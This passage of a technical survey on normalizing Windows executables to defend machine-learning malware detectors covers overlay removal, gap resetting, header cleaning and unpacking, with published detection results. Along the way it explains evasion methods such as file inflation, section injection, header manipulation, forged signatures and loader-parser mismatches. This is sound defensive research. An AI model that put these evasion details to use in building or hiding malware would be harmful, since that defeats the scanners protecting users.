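| 5 | 589,868–590,335 | Gap of 468 bytes | Overwrites it with zeros |
| 6 | 590,336–590,347 | Contents of .reloc | Keeps them |
| 7 | 590,348–590,847 | Gap of 500 bytes | Overwrites it with zeros |
| 8 | 590,848–749,999,999 | Overlay | Deletes it |

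The cleaned file has 590,848 bytes, less than 0.1% of the original.

### Deleting the overlay

To find the overlay, the cleaner adds each section's position on disk to its size on disk, which gives the point where that section ends. The overlay starts at the largest of these values:

end = max over all sections *i* of (positionᵢ + sizeᵢ).

In the XWorm file, the .reloc section ends last, at offset 590,336 + 512 = 590,848. The cleaner keeps everything before that offset and deletes the remaining 749,409,152 bytes.

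Mertens's published script looks only at the last section in the list. This works for the XWorm file but not for every program. A section for variables without starting values takes up no space on disk, so its position and size can both be zero. If such a section came last, the script would put the end of the program at byte 0 and delete the whole file. Using the highest end position among all sections avoids this.

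Another shortcut is to trim all the zeros from the end of the file. Stevens (2023) warns in *Quick Tip For Artificially Inflated PE Files* that the last section often ends in zeros too. In the XWorm file, only 12 of the 512 bytes in .reloc are contents, so trimming could also remove the other 500. The section table would then describe a section that runs past the end of the file, and a parser might treat the file as damaged.

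Trimming also fails if anything follows the zeros. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Huge Signed PE File* describes a 400-megabyte program with a fake digital signature at the end. Its sections add up to less than 2 megabytes. After removing the signature, the analyst found a 398-megabyte overlay that was all zeros. A cleaner that works from the section table deletes both the zeros and the signature.

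### Filling the gaps

When a section is larger on disk than in memory, the extra bytes at its end are a gap. The .text section of the XWorm file has 587,776 bytes on disk and 587,568 in memory, so its last 208 bytes on disk are a gap.

Some unused bytes lie between two sections, or between the section table and the first section. The overlay formula misses them because they come before the end of the last section. A cleaner can erase them by listing every byte range that the headers and sections occupy, then overwriting everything outside those ranges.

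Overwriting a gap with zeros is simpler than deleting it because the rest of the file stays in place, so the positions in the section table remain correct. Zero-filling guarantees the same normal form whatever an attacker writes into an existing gap, but not if the attacker changes the gap's length. For example, if an attacker enlarges a section on disk, the normal form contains a longer run of zeros, which may affect a detector's output. To cover both cases, the cleaner would have to rebuild the file with every section at its smallest permitted size.

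Zero-filling can also erase code that runs. Windows loads sections into memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, so the last page can include bytes past the end of a section's contents. The 208 gap bytes after .text in the XWorm file all fall within such a page, so Windows loads them too. Abusnaina and colleagues mention that attackers use gaps as code caves, places to hide instructions inside an existing program. A cleaner can easily check whether the program's first instruction is in a gap, but it has to analyse the code to find out whether a later jump leads there.

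### Sorting the header fields

The cleaner keeps the header fields that Windows needs in every program. These include the MZ mark, the pointer to the PE header, the processor type, the number of sections, the address where execution starts, and the sections' positions, sizes and access permissions.

The cleaner can blank most of the fields that Windows ignores. It overwrites the DOS stub, nearly all of the DOS header and the creation time with zeros, and must also clear any copies of the creation time in the export table, resources and debug data. It can replace section names with numbers. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2020) lists section names, the checksum and debug information among the parts that can change without affecting behaviour.

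Microsoft's documentation is not enough to tell which fields Windows ignores. The format has a field for the operating system version a program requires, but Nisi and colleagues found no check on it in Windows XP, 7 or 10, so any value works. Windows does check a similar field, the subsystem version. Each Windows version accepts a different range, and a value above 6.3 makes Windows 10 check an additional security structure.

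The cleaner has to mark the fields it must keep before it blanks anything, because the pointer in the DOS header can place the start of the PE header inside the DOS header itself. In that case, zeroing the DOS header by position would erase fields that Windows uses.

Deleting the overlay can also leave traces in the headers. A digital signature sits in the overlay, and an eight-byte entry in the optional header records its position and length. If an attacker appends a fake signature and fills in that entry, overlay removal deletes the signature but leaves the entry. The altered file and the original then have different normal forms unless the cleaner also blanks the entry.

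Blanking removes useful evidence along with the values the attacker chose. UPX, a common packer, names its sections UPX0 and UPX1, and debug data often contains the path of the folder where the program was built. The cleaner can save these details for an unpacker or a human analyst, but if it passes them to the detector, the attacker can again influence the score by changing them.

A third group consists of fields that Windows checks only in some circumstances. It verifies the checksum of a driver, for example, but not of an ordinary program. Other checks depend on the version of Windows. Nisi and colleagues found these differences:

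| Property of the file | Windows XP | Windows 7 | Windows 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred address in memory is zero | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Stated header size is too small* | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Address adjustments meant for other processors | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Execution starts inside the headers | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Section table ends beyond the program's stated size in memory | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

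*This check applies only to files whose sections are spaced more than a page apart in memory.

Blanking a field in this group can turn a valid file into one that Windows would reject. This doesn't affect the victim's program, but it may confuse the tools that process the cleaned copy next. It is safer to set the field to one fixed value that every supported version of Windows accepts, if such a value exists.

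### When the cleaner and Windows disagree

The most serious disagreement concerns section alignment, the field that sets how sections are spaced in memory. If it is smaller than a page, all three versions of Windows ignore the positions in the section table and copy the entire file into memory as it stands. The program can then run code that appears from the section table to be an overlay. Such a file doesn't even need a section table. A cleaner that applied the formula above could delete the whole malicious program and leave the detector almost nothing to examine.

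Nisi and colleagues found this error in three widely used tools: the antivirus program ClamAV, the pattern-matching tool yara and the code-analysis tool radare2. Each relied on the section table even when Windows would not. The researchers built working programs that hid the starting point of execution from yara and hid chosen pieces of code from radare2.

A program can also use header bytes that the loader ignores, because Windows copies the headers into memory. For example, a program can read data from its own DOS stub, and on Windows XP it can even start executing there. XP copies up to 4 kilobytes from the beginning of the file, whereas Windows 7 and 10 usually stop at the stated header size.

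To test these findings, the researchers used their models of the three loaders to generate 172 programs with unusual combinations of header values. Every program ran on the version of Windows it was meant for. The researchers also tested 2,543 real files from a software repository. The models predicted 979 rejections across the three versions, and Windows refused to run the file in every case.

Files that expose the disagreements are rare. Only three of the 2,543 files had any of the unusual properties, and those three contained data but no code. For 12 days in October 2020, the researchers searched new uploads to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products, and found 467 matching samples. VirusTotal was receiving about 3 million Windows programs a week, so roughly one in 10,000 matched. Of the matching samples, 301 had a section alignment below the page size,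 and 59 of those were each flagged by fewer than five products.

A cleaner could therefore leave files with a low section alignment unchanged and send them for closer inspection, with little effect on ordinary software. However, the 2,543 files came from a single repository and may not represent older or specialized programs.

Some attackers seem to know the limits of particular parsers. ClamAV expected at most 96 sections, a limit that none of the three versions of Windows enforces. The search found 77 samples with more than 96, and many of those the researchers inspected had exactly 97. When ClamAV's parser rejects a file's structure, the program skips signatures that depend on that structure. Such signatures made up 85% of its database in 2012, according to Jana and Shmatikov's *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*.

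Jana and Shmatikov looked for parsing errors with an automatic test. Their program changed one header field in a harmless file, usually by adding 1, and checked whether the file still opened or ran. If it did, the program made the same change to an infected file that a scanner recognized, and checked whether the scanner still caught it. Together with manual analysis, this test found 45 ways to evade detection without changing the malicious code. All 36 scanners they tested were vulnerable to some of them.

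For Windows programs, changes to 16 fields of the DOS header each caused one or two scanners to miss the virus. Header cleaning would undo these changes, but only if the cleaner recognized the file as a Windows program. In five other attacks, the researchers added identifying marks of another format, such as a JPEG image, to an infected program. Windows still ran the program, but four or five scanners missed the virus each time. A scanner that mistakes a program for an image will not run its PE cleaner on it.

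Jana and Shmatikov conclude that "normalization is no easier than parsing," because a normalizer has to parse the file before it can rewrite it. They also reject blocking every malformed file, citing a finding that up to 68% of Windows programs in circulation break the official format rules in some way. That figure is consistent with the three unusual files out of 2,543, because most deviations from the rules make no difference to the parsers that Nisi and colleagues compared. A scanner can therefore single out the few that do.

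A scanner that protects several versions of Windows faces a further difficulty. Let *U*ᵢ(*x*) be the set of bytes in file *x* that version *i* uses. To avoid deleting anything that might matter, the cleaner must keep

*U*₁(*x*) ∪ *U*₂(*x*) ∪ … ∪ *U*ₙ(*x*),

the bytes that at least one of the *n* versions uses. Each version added to the list can only enlarge this set. If the list includes Windows XP, for instance, the cleaner may have to keep bytes in the header area that have no effect on a victim with Windows 10, and an attacker can fill them freely.

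Nisi and colleagues recommend letting users choose which loader a tool should imitate. That suits a scanner installed on the protected computer, which can detect the Windows version. A scanner on a mail server may be unable to determine which computer will open an attachment. It could produce one normal form per version and flag the file if the detector flags any of them, but this takes more processing and raises the risk of false alarms.

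The scanner and the victim interpret a file the same way if they use the same parser. ClamAV resisted two of the 2012 attacks on compressed files because it used a library closely related to the program that opens those files. Jana and Shmatikov suggest that applications could parse a file and pass the result to the scanner. Since a malformed file may exploit a bug in the parser, they would run the parser with few privileges. On Windows, the scanner could have the operating system map a program into memory without starting it, and then examine the result. That would show which bytes Windows loads, but not which bytes the program later reads from its own file on disk.

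### What legitimate programs and malware keep in the overlay

Self-extracting archives and many installers keep their compressed files in the overlay, so removing it leaves the detector only the standard unpacking program. An overlay can also be a complete file in another format. ZIP tools skip unfamiliar bytes at the beginning of an archive, so the same file can run as a Windows program and open as a ZIP archive. When Jana and Shmatikov put 1,024 random bytes in front of an infected ZIP archive, 12 of 36 scanners missed the infection.

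Digital signatures are also stored in the overlay. A signature lets Windows check who published a program and whether anyone has changed it since. It covers nearly all the rest of the file, so blanking the headers invalidates the signature even if the cleaner keeps it. The scanner therefore has to verify the signature on the original file before cleaning.

Checking only whether a signature is present would be dangerous. In a 2017 study cited by Nisi and colleagues, Kim and colleagues copied signatures from harmless programs into malicious ones. Many antivirus products did not detect that the signatures were invalid for their new files, and did not analyse the malware.

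Malware can also use the overlay for its own data. Mertens warns that overlays, although usually zeros, sometimes contain settings or shellcode, a compact block of instructions that the malware loads and runs. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), part of a catalogue of attackers' methods, describes a macOS sample of the LightSpy spyware whose last 464 bytes were an encrypted configuration file. Deleting those bytes would leave the program's code intact but remove settings that it needs and that an analyst would want.

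### Delete the overlay, classify it or report its size?

Deleting the overlay gives the strongest guarantee, but the detector will then miss malware whose only incriminating part is in the overlay.

A scanner can recover some of that evidence by classifying the overlay separately. One detector computes a score *f*(*p*) for the program without its overlay, another computes *g*(*o*) for the overlay, and the scanner flags the file if either score exceeds its threshold. If *f* flags the program, no harmless-looking overlay can reverse the verdict. The overlay detector is also a second source of false alarms. If each detector flags 0.5% of harmless files, together they flag between 0.5% and 1%.

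Averaging the two scores would remove this protection. Suppose the scanner flags files with an average above 0.6, and a malicious program scores 0.9 on its own. An attacker who appends an overlay that scores 0.1 lowers the average to 0.5, and the file passes.

Separate classification works best when the scanner can open the overlay. If the overlay contains an archive, the scanner can extract the files and examine each one. In 2012, Jana and Shmatikov tested scanners on 11 archive formats, two of them self-extracting, and every scanner failed to support at least five. An encrypted overlay is harder still, because it looks like random data until the program decrypts it, and the compressed data in harmless installers looks much the same.

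The third option is to delete the overlay but give the detector its size. This keeps some evidence without exposing the detector to the content. However, an attacker can choose the size by appending bytes. If the model has learned that overlays of 20 to 30 megabytes usually belong to harmless installers, the attacker can add one of 25 megabytes. Training the model so that its maliciousness score never falls as the overlay grows would prevent this, but legitimate installers might then look suspicious because their overlays are large.

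Size is more useful for choosing which files to unpack or send to an analyst than for scoring them, so a scanner can leave it out of the score. An overlay far larger than the program and made up of a single repeated byte, as in the XWorm file, deserves attention even though its content is worthless.

### Inflated files and debloat

The XWorm file was so large because many security tools skip big files to save time. Adding junk to exceed their size limits is called inflation. The attacker still has little data to deliver, because repeated bytes compress extremely well. The archive that delivered the 750-megabyte program was only about 1.1 megabytes. Inflation can also keep a file out of a sandbox, an isolated machine where analysts run suspicious programs, and out of VirusTotal, which limits the size of uploads.

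Attackers have put padding in several parts of the file. Except for the XWorm case, the examples below come from MITRE ATT&CK, each with the year of the report that ATT&CK cites for it.

| Year | Malware | Where the added data was |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Emissary | End of the file |
| 2018 | Comnie | End of the file, 64 megabytes |
| 2020 | Grandoreiro | Images in the resources, making files of at least 300 megabytes |
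| 2022 | Black Basta | Before the PE header |
| 2024 | XWorm | End of the file, about 749 megabytes |

Attackers were already putting padding outside the overlay by 2020, but some still appended zeros in 2024, presumably because this worked against some tools. These cases therefore do not show a steady move away from the overlay. The catalogue records individual cases, so it cannot show how common each location was. It also includes padding added for purposes other than increasing file size. Black Basta's added data, for example, was meant to stop automatic scanners from identifying the malware.

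Overlay removal would have had no effect on Grandoreiro's images because they were in the resource section, which Windows loads. Deleting all resources would remove useful evidence from ordinary software, so a cleaner has to identify which ones are junk.

The open-source tool debloat tries to automate that decision. According to the *Debloat* page on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python software, it removes 100 to 800 megabytes of junk and can handle ten common inflation methods. It works on overlays, resources and other sections. The Canadian government's malware-analysis system, AssemblyLine, uses it, and so does MWDB, a malware database run by the Polish computer emergency team.

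Debloat's coverage has widened. An early description on PyPI lists only partial support for files with junk inside a section. By the time of a later description, the tool fully supported these files and could recognize but not clean installers made with NSIS, a free installer builder. Version 1.7.1 extracts every file from an NSIS installer, along with the script that controls the installation, so that an analyst can see which files may be malicious. This is close to classifying the overlay separately, except that the analyst makes the judgement.

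Debloat recognizes junk by looking for patterns and testing how well data compresses. Long runs of zeros compress to almost nothing, while program code compresses much less. The developer has to judge where to set the threshold, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.15 to catch junk that compresses less well, according to a changelog reproduced by Safety. Earlier versions sometimes removed too much of the program. The changelog also lists a known fault in which the option to preserve a digital signature doesn't always work when the junk is in the overlay.

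The developer reports that debloat succeeds on 97.8% of inflated files. Many of the failures involve junk that is too random to compress, because it resembles encrypted or compressed data that the program might need. For these files, the tool can delete the whole overlay as a last resort.

That last resort is debloat's only overlay method with the guarantee against appended bytes. The ordinary method keeps whatever does not look like junk, so an attacker can still append content that survives it and influences the detector. This is acceptable for debloat's purpose of making files small enough to analyse. A scanner that uses debloat before a machine-learning detector would still have to remove the remaining overlay from the copy it scores.

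A cleaner should also keep the original file, so that an analyst can recover any supposed junk that turns out to be part of the malware. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Azul Plugin Debloat* saves the cleaned program as a separate file linked to the original. In its published example, the plugin records that it removed 46.7 kibibytes of junk from the resources and produced a cleaned file of 226,622 bytes.

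## How much evasion does cleaning the file stop?

If a cleaner gives an altered file the same normal form as the original, the alteration cannot change the detector's verdict. The practical benefit depends on which changes attackers use and how much evidence the detector loses. *Towards A Framework for Preprocessing Analysis of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Schultz and Duby, 2022) examines common attack techniques and concludes that preprocessing can reduce most of the changes they make. Abusnaina and colleagues (2023) tested the idea most directly, by measuring detection rates with and without each of their three cleaning steps.

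### Four attacks on five detectors

The study used 9,000 malicious Windows programs that first appeared between 2017 and 2020, taken from VirusShare, an online malware archive. Its 8,817 harmless programs came from standard installations of Windows XP, 7, 8, 8.1 and 10. The researchers trained each detector on 6,000 harmless programs and 6,000 malicious ones from 2017 to 2019. They tested it on the other 2,817 harmless programs and 3,000 newer malicious ones from 2020.

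When several samples from one malware family had the same EMBER features, the researchers kept only the earliest. This prevented near-copies from raising a detector's score, and it is one reason the detection rates are far below those in the original EMBER paper.

Two of the detectors were MalConv and a set of decision trees using EMBER's features. A monotone version of EMBER used only features that cannot decrease when an attacker adds content. An image model treated each byte as a grey pixel and classified the resulting image with a neural network. The last detector was the researchers' own graph model, which computes many of its features separately for each section of the file.

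The researchers trained five versions of each detector: one on the original files, one for each cleaning step alone, and one on files cleaned with all three steps. The versions tested on cleaned files had therefore also been trained on cleaned files.

The researchers then altered the malicious test files in four ways. Header stripping removed header values and debug information. Padding appended bytes from programs in the Windows system folder. The gap attack wrote random bytes into the filler between sections. Section injection added sections from harmless system programs until the file had ten. The researchers left the harmless test files unchanged.

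### Why identical scores matter

The table gives the percentage of malware that the EMBER trees detected at 1% false positives.

| Cleaning | No attack | Header stripping | Padding | Gap attack | Section injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.46 | 7.30 | 2.37 | 52.92 | 30.73 |
| Overlay removal | 50.63 | 6.50 | 50.63 | 46.78 | 39.00 |
| Header cleaning | 33.20 | 33.20 | 0.20 | 35.65 | 17.78 |
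| Gap resetting | 52.98 | 5.63 | 1.00 | 50.88 | 27.25 |
| All three | 24.53 | 24.53 | 24.53 | 5.70 | 17.46 |

Without cleaning, padding reduced the number of malicious programs that EMBER caught from about 1,630 to 71. With overlay removal, EMBER caught 50.63% whether or not the attacker had padded the files.

The two scores are identical because a padded file and its original have the same normal form, so EMBER classifies both the same way for each of the 3,000 programs. A defence that only made padding less effective would leave a small difference between the scores. Identical scores therefore show that the attacker can no longer influence the detector through that part of the file.

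A detector's scores can also be identical because it never responded to the change. The graph model, for example, caught 50.50% of uncleaned malware with or without padding. EMBER's score fell to 2.37% without cleaning, so this can't explain its identical scores.

Cleaning one part of the file does not stop attacks that use other parts. After header cleaning alone, EMBER detected 33.20% of malware with stripped headers but only 0.20% of padded malware. An attacker who can choose among the four attacks will use the one with the lowest detection rate in the row. Against that attacker, overlay removal alone raised EMBER's detection rate only from 2.37% to 6.50%, because header stripping still worked.

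### What EMBER lost

Together, the three steps cut EMBER's detection of unaltered malware from 54.46% to 24.53%, or about 30 percentage points. Header cleaning had the largest effect, lowering detection by 21 points on its own, compared with about 4 for overlay removal and 1.5 for gap resetting.

The loss is much smaller on a less strict measure, the area under the curve (AUC), where EMBER fell only from 91.15% to 87.82%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Most malware still scored above most harmless software, but at 1% false positives the threshold depends on the 28 or so harmless files with the highest scores. If cleaning makes a few dozen harmless programs look more like malware, the threshold has to rise above their scores, and much of the malware then falls below it.

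The other detectors lost less, as this table of detection rates at 1% false positives shows.

| Detector | No cleaning, no attack | No cleaning, most damaging attack | All three steps, no attack | All three steps, section injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 54.46 | 2.37 (padding) | 24.53 | 17.46 |
| Monotone EMBER | 33.70 | 17.77 (section injection) | 27.87 | 26.74 |
| Image model | 52.17 | 0.80 (padding) | 45.46 | 42.12 |
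| MalConv | 46.93 | 27.37 (header stripping) | 40.75 | 31.51 |
| Graph model | 50.50 | 48.59 (header stripping) | 51.74 | 51.33 |

The image model gained the most from cleaning. Its detection of unaltered malware fell by about 7 points, but padding, which had made it almost useless, no longer had any effect. The graph model caught slightly more malware after cleaning, but its threshold is based on 28 harmless files, so a change of 1 point could easily be chance.

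### Section injection gets through

The cleaner keeps injected sections because the section table lists them like any others. Under section injection, EMBER detected 30.73% of malware without cleaning and 17.46% with all three cleaning steps. The rate was lower with cleaning mainly because EMBER already detected less malware that way before the attack. Injection reduced the number of detections by 29% with cleaning and by 44% without it. EMBER did best against this attack with overlay removal alone, detecting 39.00% of malware.

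In tests by Abusnaina and colleagues, preprocessing reduced the losses from section injection for some models but not for MalConv, although they conclude that it cannot mitigate the attack. The image model lost about 20 points without preprocessing and only 3 with it. The monotone version of EMBER lost 16 points without it and 1 with it. MalConv caught about 31% of the injected malware either way.

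The researchers explain the monotone result by noting that adding a section also overwrites some unused bytes, which removes content the model would otherwise have counted. Once the cleaner has reset those bytes in every file, overwriting them makes no difference. The researchers don't explain the image model's improvement, and that improvement doesn't guarantee protection against other injected content.

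The graph model caught 51.74% of cleaned malware without an attack and 51.33% under section injection, a difference of about 12 programs out of 3,000. Injecting a section leaves the features of the original sections largely intact, so the model still receives the evidence that the program is malicious. The cleaner doesn't change the injected sections, so this protection comes from the model's design.

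### Five commercial products

The researchers also sent files through VirusTotal to products from Avast, Arcabit, McAfee, BitDefender and Malwarebytes. They numbered the products in random order because the terms of use forbid direct comparisons. The table gives the percentage of malware each product detected.

| Engine | Unaltered malware, no cleaning | Unaltered malware, all three steps | Section injection, no cleaning | Section injection, all three steps |
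|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.38 | 31.58 | 15.06 | 14.45 |
| 2 | 89.32 | 83.68 | 69.01 | 76.70 |
| 3 | 73.19 | 75.21 | 14.26 | 13.50 |
| 4 | 73.15 | 78.92 | 48.06 | 48.19 |
| 5 | 82.22 | 92.61 | 60.93 | 58.91 |

Cleaning improved the detection of unaltered malware in four of the five engines, even without retraining on cleaned files. Abusnaina and colleagues suggest that the malware already contained material that misled the engines, and that cleaning removed it. But the engines may also have flagged files for being stripped, since the header-stripping attack, meant to evade detection, increased it in the same four engines. The paper doesn't report false positive rates for the commercial products, so it doesn't show whether cleaning would also have made them flag more harmless programs.

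Padding lowered engine 2's detection rate from 89.32% to 75.66% and engine 3's from 73.19% to 63.30%. Removing the overlay stopped this evasion in both engines. Section injection reduced engine 3's detection rate far more, and the engine then missed about six out of seven malicious programs whether or not the files were cleaned.

### Weaknesses of the test

Every harmless program in the study came from Microsoft, so a detector trained on this collection can do well by recognizing traces of Microsoft's build tools. Header cleaning removes many of these traces, which could explain part of EMBER's heavy loss. A second experiment, which used no harmless files, supports this explanation. When the researchers trained EMBER to distinguish spyware from malware that downloads other malware, its F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken identifications, fell only from 88.24% to 87.73% after cleaning.

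The choice of harmless files may also have made some results look too good. The collection contained no installers from other companies, which are among the programs most likely to lose useful content when their overlays are removed. The paper describes removing near-duplicates from the malware but not from the harmless files, so versions of one Windows program might appear in both the training and test data. However, the padding and injected sections also came from Windows system files, so they closely resembled what the detectors had learned to classify as harmless. An attacker who copied from other software might have had less success.

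If the cleaner had erased everything the attack wrote, EMBER would have caught unaltered malware and malware with overwritten gaps at the same rate after cleaning, but the rates differed. After gap resetting alone, it caught 52.98% of the unaltered malware and 50.88% of the malware with overwritten gaps. After all three steps, it caught 24.53% and 5.70%, respectively.

For the other four detectors, the pairs match. MalConv, for example, caught 47.05% after gap resetting with or without the attack. EMBER's AUC after gap resetting alone is also the same in both cases. The cleaner therefore probably did erase the random bytes, and the discrepancy may come from how the researchers extracted EMBER's features or recorded its results. The paper doesn't comment on it, so its figures do not establish that gap resetting closes this channel for EMBER.

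The attacks also used a fixed recipe, without searching for the bytes or sections that would best fool a particular detector. This probably explains why padding had no effect on uncleaned MalConv, which optimized attacks defeat easily. The fixed recipe matters little for overlays, because the proof of overlay removal covers any content an attacker appends. No such proof exists for section injection, and an attacker who chose sections to evade the cleaned EMBER model would probably push its detection rate below 17.46%.

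Abusnaina and colleagues do not report running the altered malware. If injection broke some of the samples, the attack was less useful to criminals than the detection rates suggest.

### Measurements since 2023

More recent experiments have measured attacks more often than cleaning, and they confirm that section injection still works. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) tested changes on a proxy model, which an attacker trains as a stand-in for the real target. Injecting two sections from harmless programs changed the verdict to harmless for 39.0% of malicious files. Two additions to the import table did so for only 2.9%. With eight of each, the rate reached 50.8%.

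Attackers can also search for effective sections automatically. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* cites a test of GAMMA, a method that repeatedly recombines material from harmless programs and keeps what lowers the detector's score. Across 200 samples, injecting sections with GAMMA reduced the average number of VirusTotal products detecting each sample from 46.56 to 34.50.

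Abusnaina and colleagues tested each attack with one fixed recipe, so their results don't show how detection changes as the attacker alters more bytes. For EXE-Bench, Ponte and colleagues measured the share of altered malware that a detector still catches when the attacker may insert or replace at most *ε* bytes. They repeated this for values of *ε* into the megabytes and used the area under the resulting curve as the robustness score. A similar curve for each cleaning step would show whether cleaning still helps when the attacker injects a lot of content, but EXE-Bench ranks detectors and does not compare cleaned files with uncleaned ones.

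The closest recent study measured how much a detector relies on the bytes that a cleaner would remove. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) applied integrated gradients to MalConv and to BBDNN, a deeper network that also reads raw bytes. This method estimates each byte's influence by averaging the model's sensitivity over small steps from an empty file to the real one. They used 210 malicious programs and 210 harmless ones from Windows 11.

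Gaps accounted for 26% of the measured influence on MalConv for harmless programs and 9% for malware. For BBDNN, the shares were 41% and 11%. The section with the program's code accounted for about half in every case. Gap bytes therefore seem to be part of what leads both networks to classify a program as harmless, which would help an attacker who fills gaps.

Overlays had no measured influence, but they could still affect the networks' results on other files. MalConv read only the first megabyte of each file and BBDNN the first 100 kilobytes, and most of the samples were longer than a megabyte.

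In the 2023 study, MalConv caught 46.93% of malware when trained and tested on original files and 47.05% when trained and tested on files with reset gaps. Detection barely changed, even though a cleaner that resets gaps can remove a quarter of what influences a model. Apparently a model can rely on gap bytes when they are available and learn to do without them when they are not. The quarter figure comes from the other study, which used different data and a separately trained model, so this is only an indication. It suggests that adding a cleaner to a finished detector is riskier than training a new detector on cleaned files.

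### PEberus looks for tampering

A detector can also treat a filled free region as a sign of tampering. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes PEberus, which flags suspicious overlays, filled gaps and duplicate sections instead of erasing them. The paper presents this as a way to address the semantic gap, the difference between what a detector reads in a file and what Windows does with it. PEberus also combines several classifiers and has a stateful defence, which uses earlier files to help assess a new one.

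PEberus won the defence track of a competition that Microsoft ran in 2020. The defenders could not choose or instruct the attackers, who tried to get malware past the defences. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) describes black-box conditions, in which attackers could submit files but had no access to the models' internals. *Against All Odds* reports that PEberus resisted a variety of their attacks.

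Unlike the attackers in the 2023 study, these attackers responded to the defences. But a competition is a poor way to find out which part of a defence worked. PEberus combined its flags with several models and a memory of earlier files, and there was no version without the flags to compare it with. The result also depends on who took part and how long they kept trying.

CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* describes how Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin bypassed all three models, including one they had submitted to the defence track themselves. They disguised the malware by encoding it and added imports that the program never used, and they got past all three models after changing the encoding. Flagging or erasing overlays and gaps would not have stopped them, because their method did not depend on those regions. The pair also won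 the anti-malware attack track the following year, according to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC*.

### Flagging compared with erasing

Erasing padding makes it useless, while flagging it can harm the attacker, because a malicious program that might have escaped detection without padding may now stand out. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* supports this idea, finding that large changes made to evade detection can reveal the attacker's technique, so attackers have to keep their changes small. It also found that files altered to fool one detector usually work less well against others, which favours PEberus's use of several models.

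Flagging requires a threshold, and an attacker can avoid crossing it. If a scanner flags files that are more than 60% overlay, the attacker can append 300 kilobytes to a 200-kilobyte program without triggering the flag. If the detector still reads the whole file, the attacker then controls most of its input. Erasing the overlay would remove all the bytes the attacker appended.

Flags also cause false alarms on programs that are unusual for legitimate reasons. Many installers, for example, have large overlays. Abusnaina and colleagues note that the contents of gaps can depend on the compiler, so a gap that isn't all zeros may be normal. A cleaner can reset such a gap without deciding whether anyone tampered with it.

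Flagging duplicate sections is better than deleting them. Windows loads these sections and the program may use them, so deleting one could hide part of the malware from the detector. Flagging leaves the file intact, but it catches only careless injection, since an attacker can inject sections that differ from one another.

A scanner can compute flags from the original file and a verdict from the cleaned one, then treat the file as malicious if either is positive. As with separate scores for a program and its overlay, the flags can only add suspicion, and they cause additional false alarms. If only the flags catch a piece of malware, the attacker can still evade detection by removing the suspicious overlay.

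The scanner could reduce those false alarms by sending flagged files for closer examination. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) presents a layered system that first compares a file with known signatures, which takes hundredths of a second, and then applies a static model, which takes a fraction of a second. If the model's score lies between two thresholds, the system runs the program in a sandbox, often for several seconds. If flagged files also went to the sandbox, an unusual installer would be delayed instead of raising an alarm. But attackers can exploit the delay. In the experiments, attackers who knew more about the system evaded it more effectively and also slowed it down.

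## Can packed malware be unpacked before it is classified?

A packed program stays compressed or encrypted until it runs, so cleaning the overlay, gaps and headers does not expose it. A normalizer has to recover the program before the detector can classify it.

Packing is a reusable transformation because a packer needs almost no information about the program it hides. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, ran nine commercial and free packers on 50,724 Windows programs. Obsidium packed the largest share, 95%, and PELock the smallest, 30%. The researchers also wrote a simple packer, AES-Encrypter, which packed all but one of the programs. When they compared the packed programs with the originals, 94.56% behaved the same way.

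Estimates of how much malware is packed vary with the collection. *WaveAtlas* (2016) cites a 2010 analysis that found packing in more than 95% of 100,000 samples, but 56% of those samples came from one malware family. Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in 75% of the malware and as many as half of the harmless programs that a security company received from its customers. Software companies pack their products to protect their code and prevent licence abuse.

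### Unpacking as normalization

To guarantee that packing a program *x* with a packer *P* doesn't change the verdict, the normalizer *N* must satisfy *N*(*P*(*x*)) = *N*(*x*). An unpacker that recovered exactly *x* from *P*(*x*), and left programs that aren't packed unchanged, would meet this condition. If an attacker packs a program several times, the normalizer can keep unpacking until no packed layer remains.

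Unpacking has to come before the other cleaning steps. AES-Encrypter stores the encrypted program in the overlay, so a cleaner that deletes the overlay before unpacking the file removes the malware and keeps the harmless-looking routine that would have decrypted it. This could affect many files. *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (Zhong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports overlays in 87.7% of the packed samples examined. In files packed with the packer MEW, the overlay took up 79% of the file on average, although some of that may be padding. The normalizer also has to clean the unpacked program, because an attacker can add filler before packing it.

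### Unpackers for particular formats

A format-specific unpacker reverses the work of one packer, much as an archive tool opens a ZIP file. It can often recover something close to the original program without running the malware. But someone has to write and maintain an unpacker for every format. ReversingLabs says in *the hunt for ntcrypt exposing a malicious packer* that it continually adds support for new packers to its analysis engine, including some that serve only to hide malware.

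The normalizer must also choose the right unpacker. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) describes how identifying the packer lets antivirus engines apply targeted unpacking routines. To test how reliable this identification is, Zhong and colleagues collected 81 unpackers and about 160,000 Windows programs from VirusShare, dating from 2017 to 2026. They treated successful unpacking as evidence of which packer had produced a file.

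On a separate test set of about 30,000 files, seven open-source tools named the correct packer for only 44.8% of packed samples on average. For one file packed with Themida, different tools reported UPX, ASPack, tElock and no packing. Pooling the tools' signatures raised the rate to 65.2%, and adding checks taken from the unpackers' source code raised it to 89.6%. These rates depend on labels from successful unpacking, so they are weak evidence of how well the tools identify packers that none of the 81 unpackers can handle.

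Even deciding whether a file is packed can be difficult. Many tools measure its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*b*) log₂ *p*(*b*),

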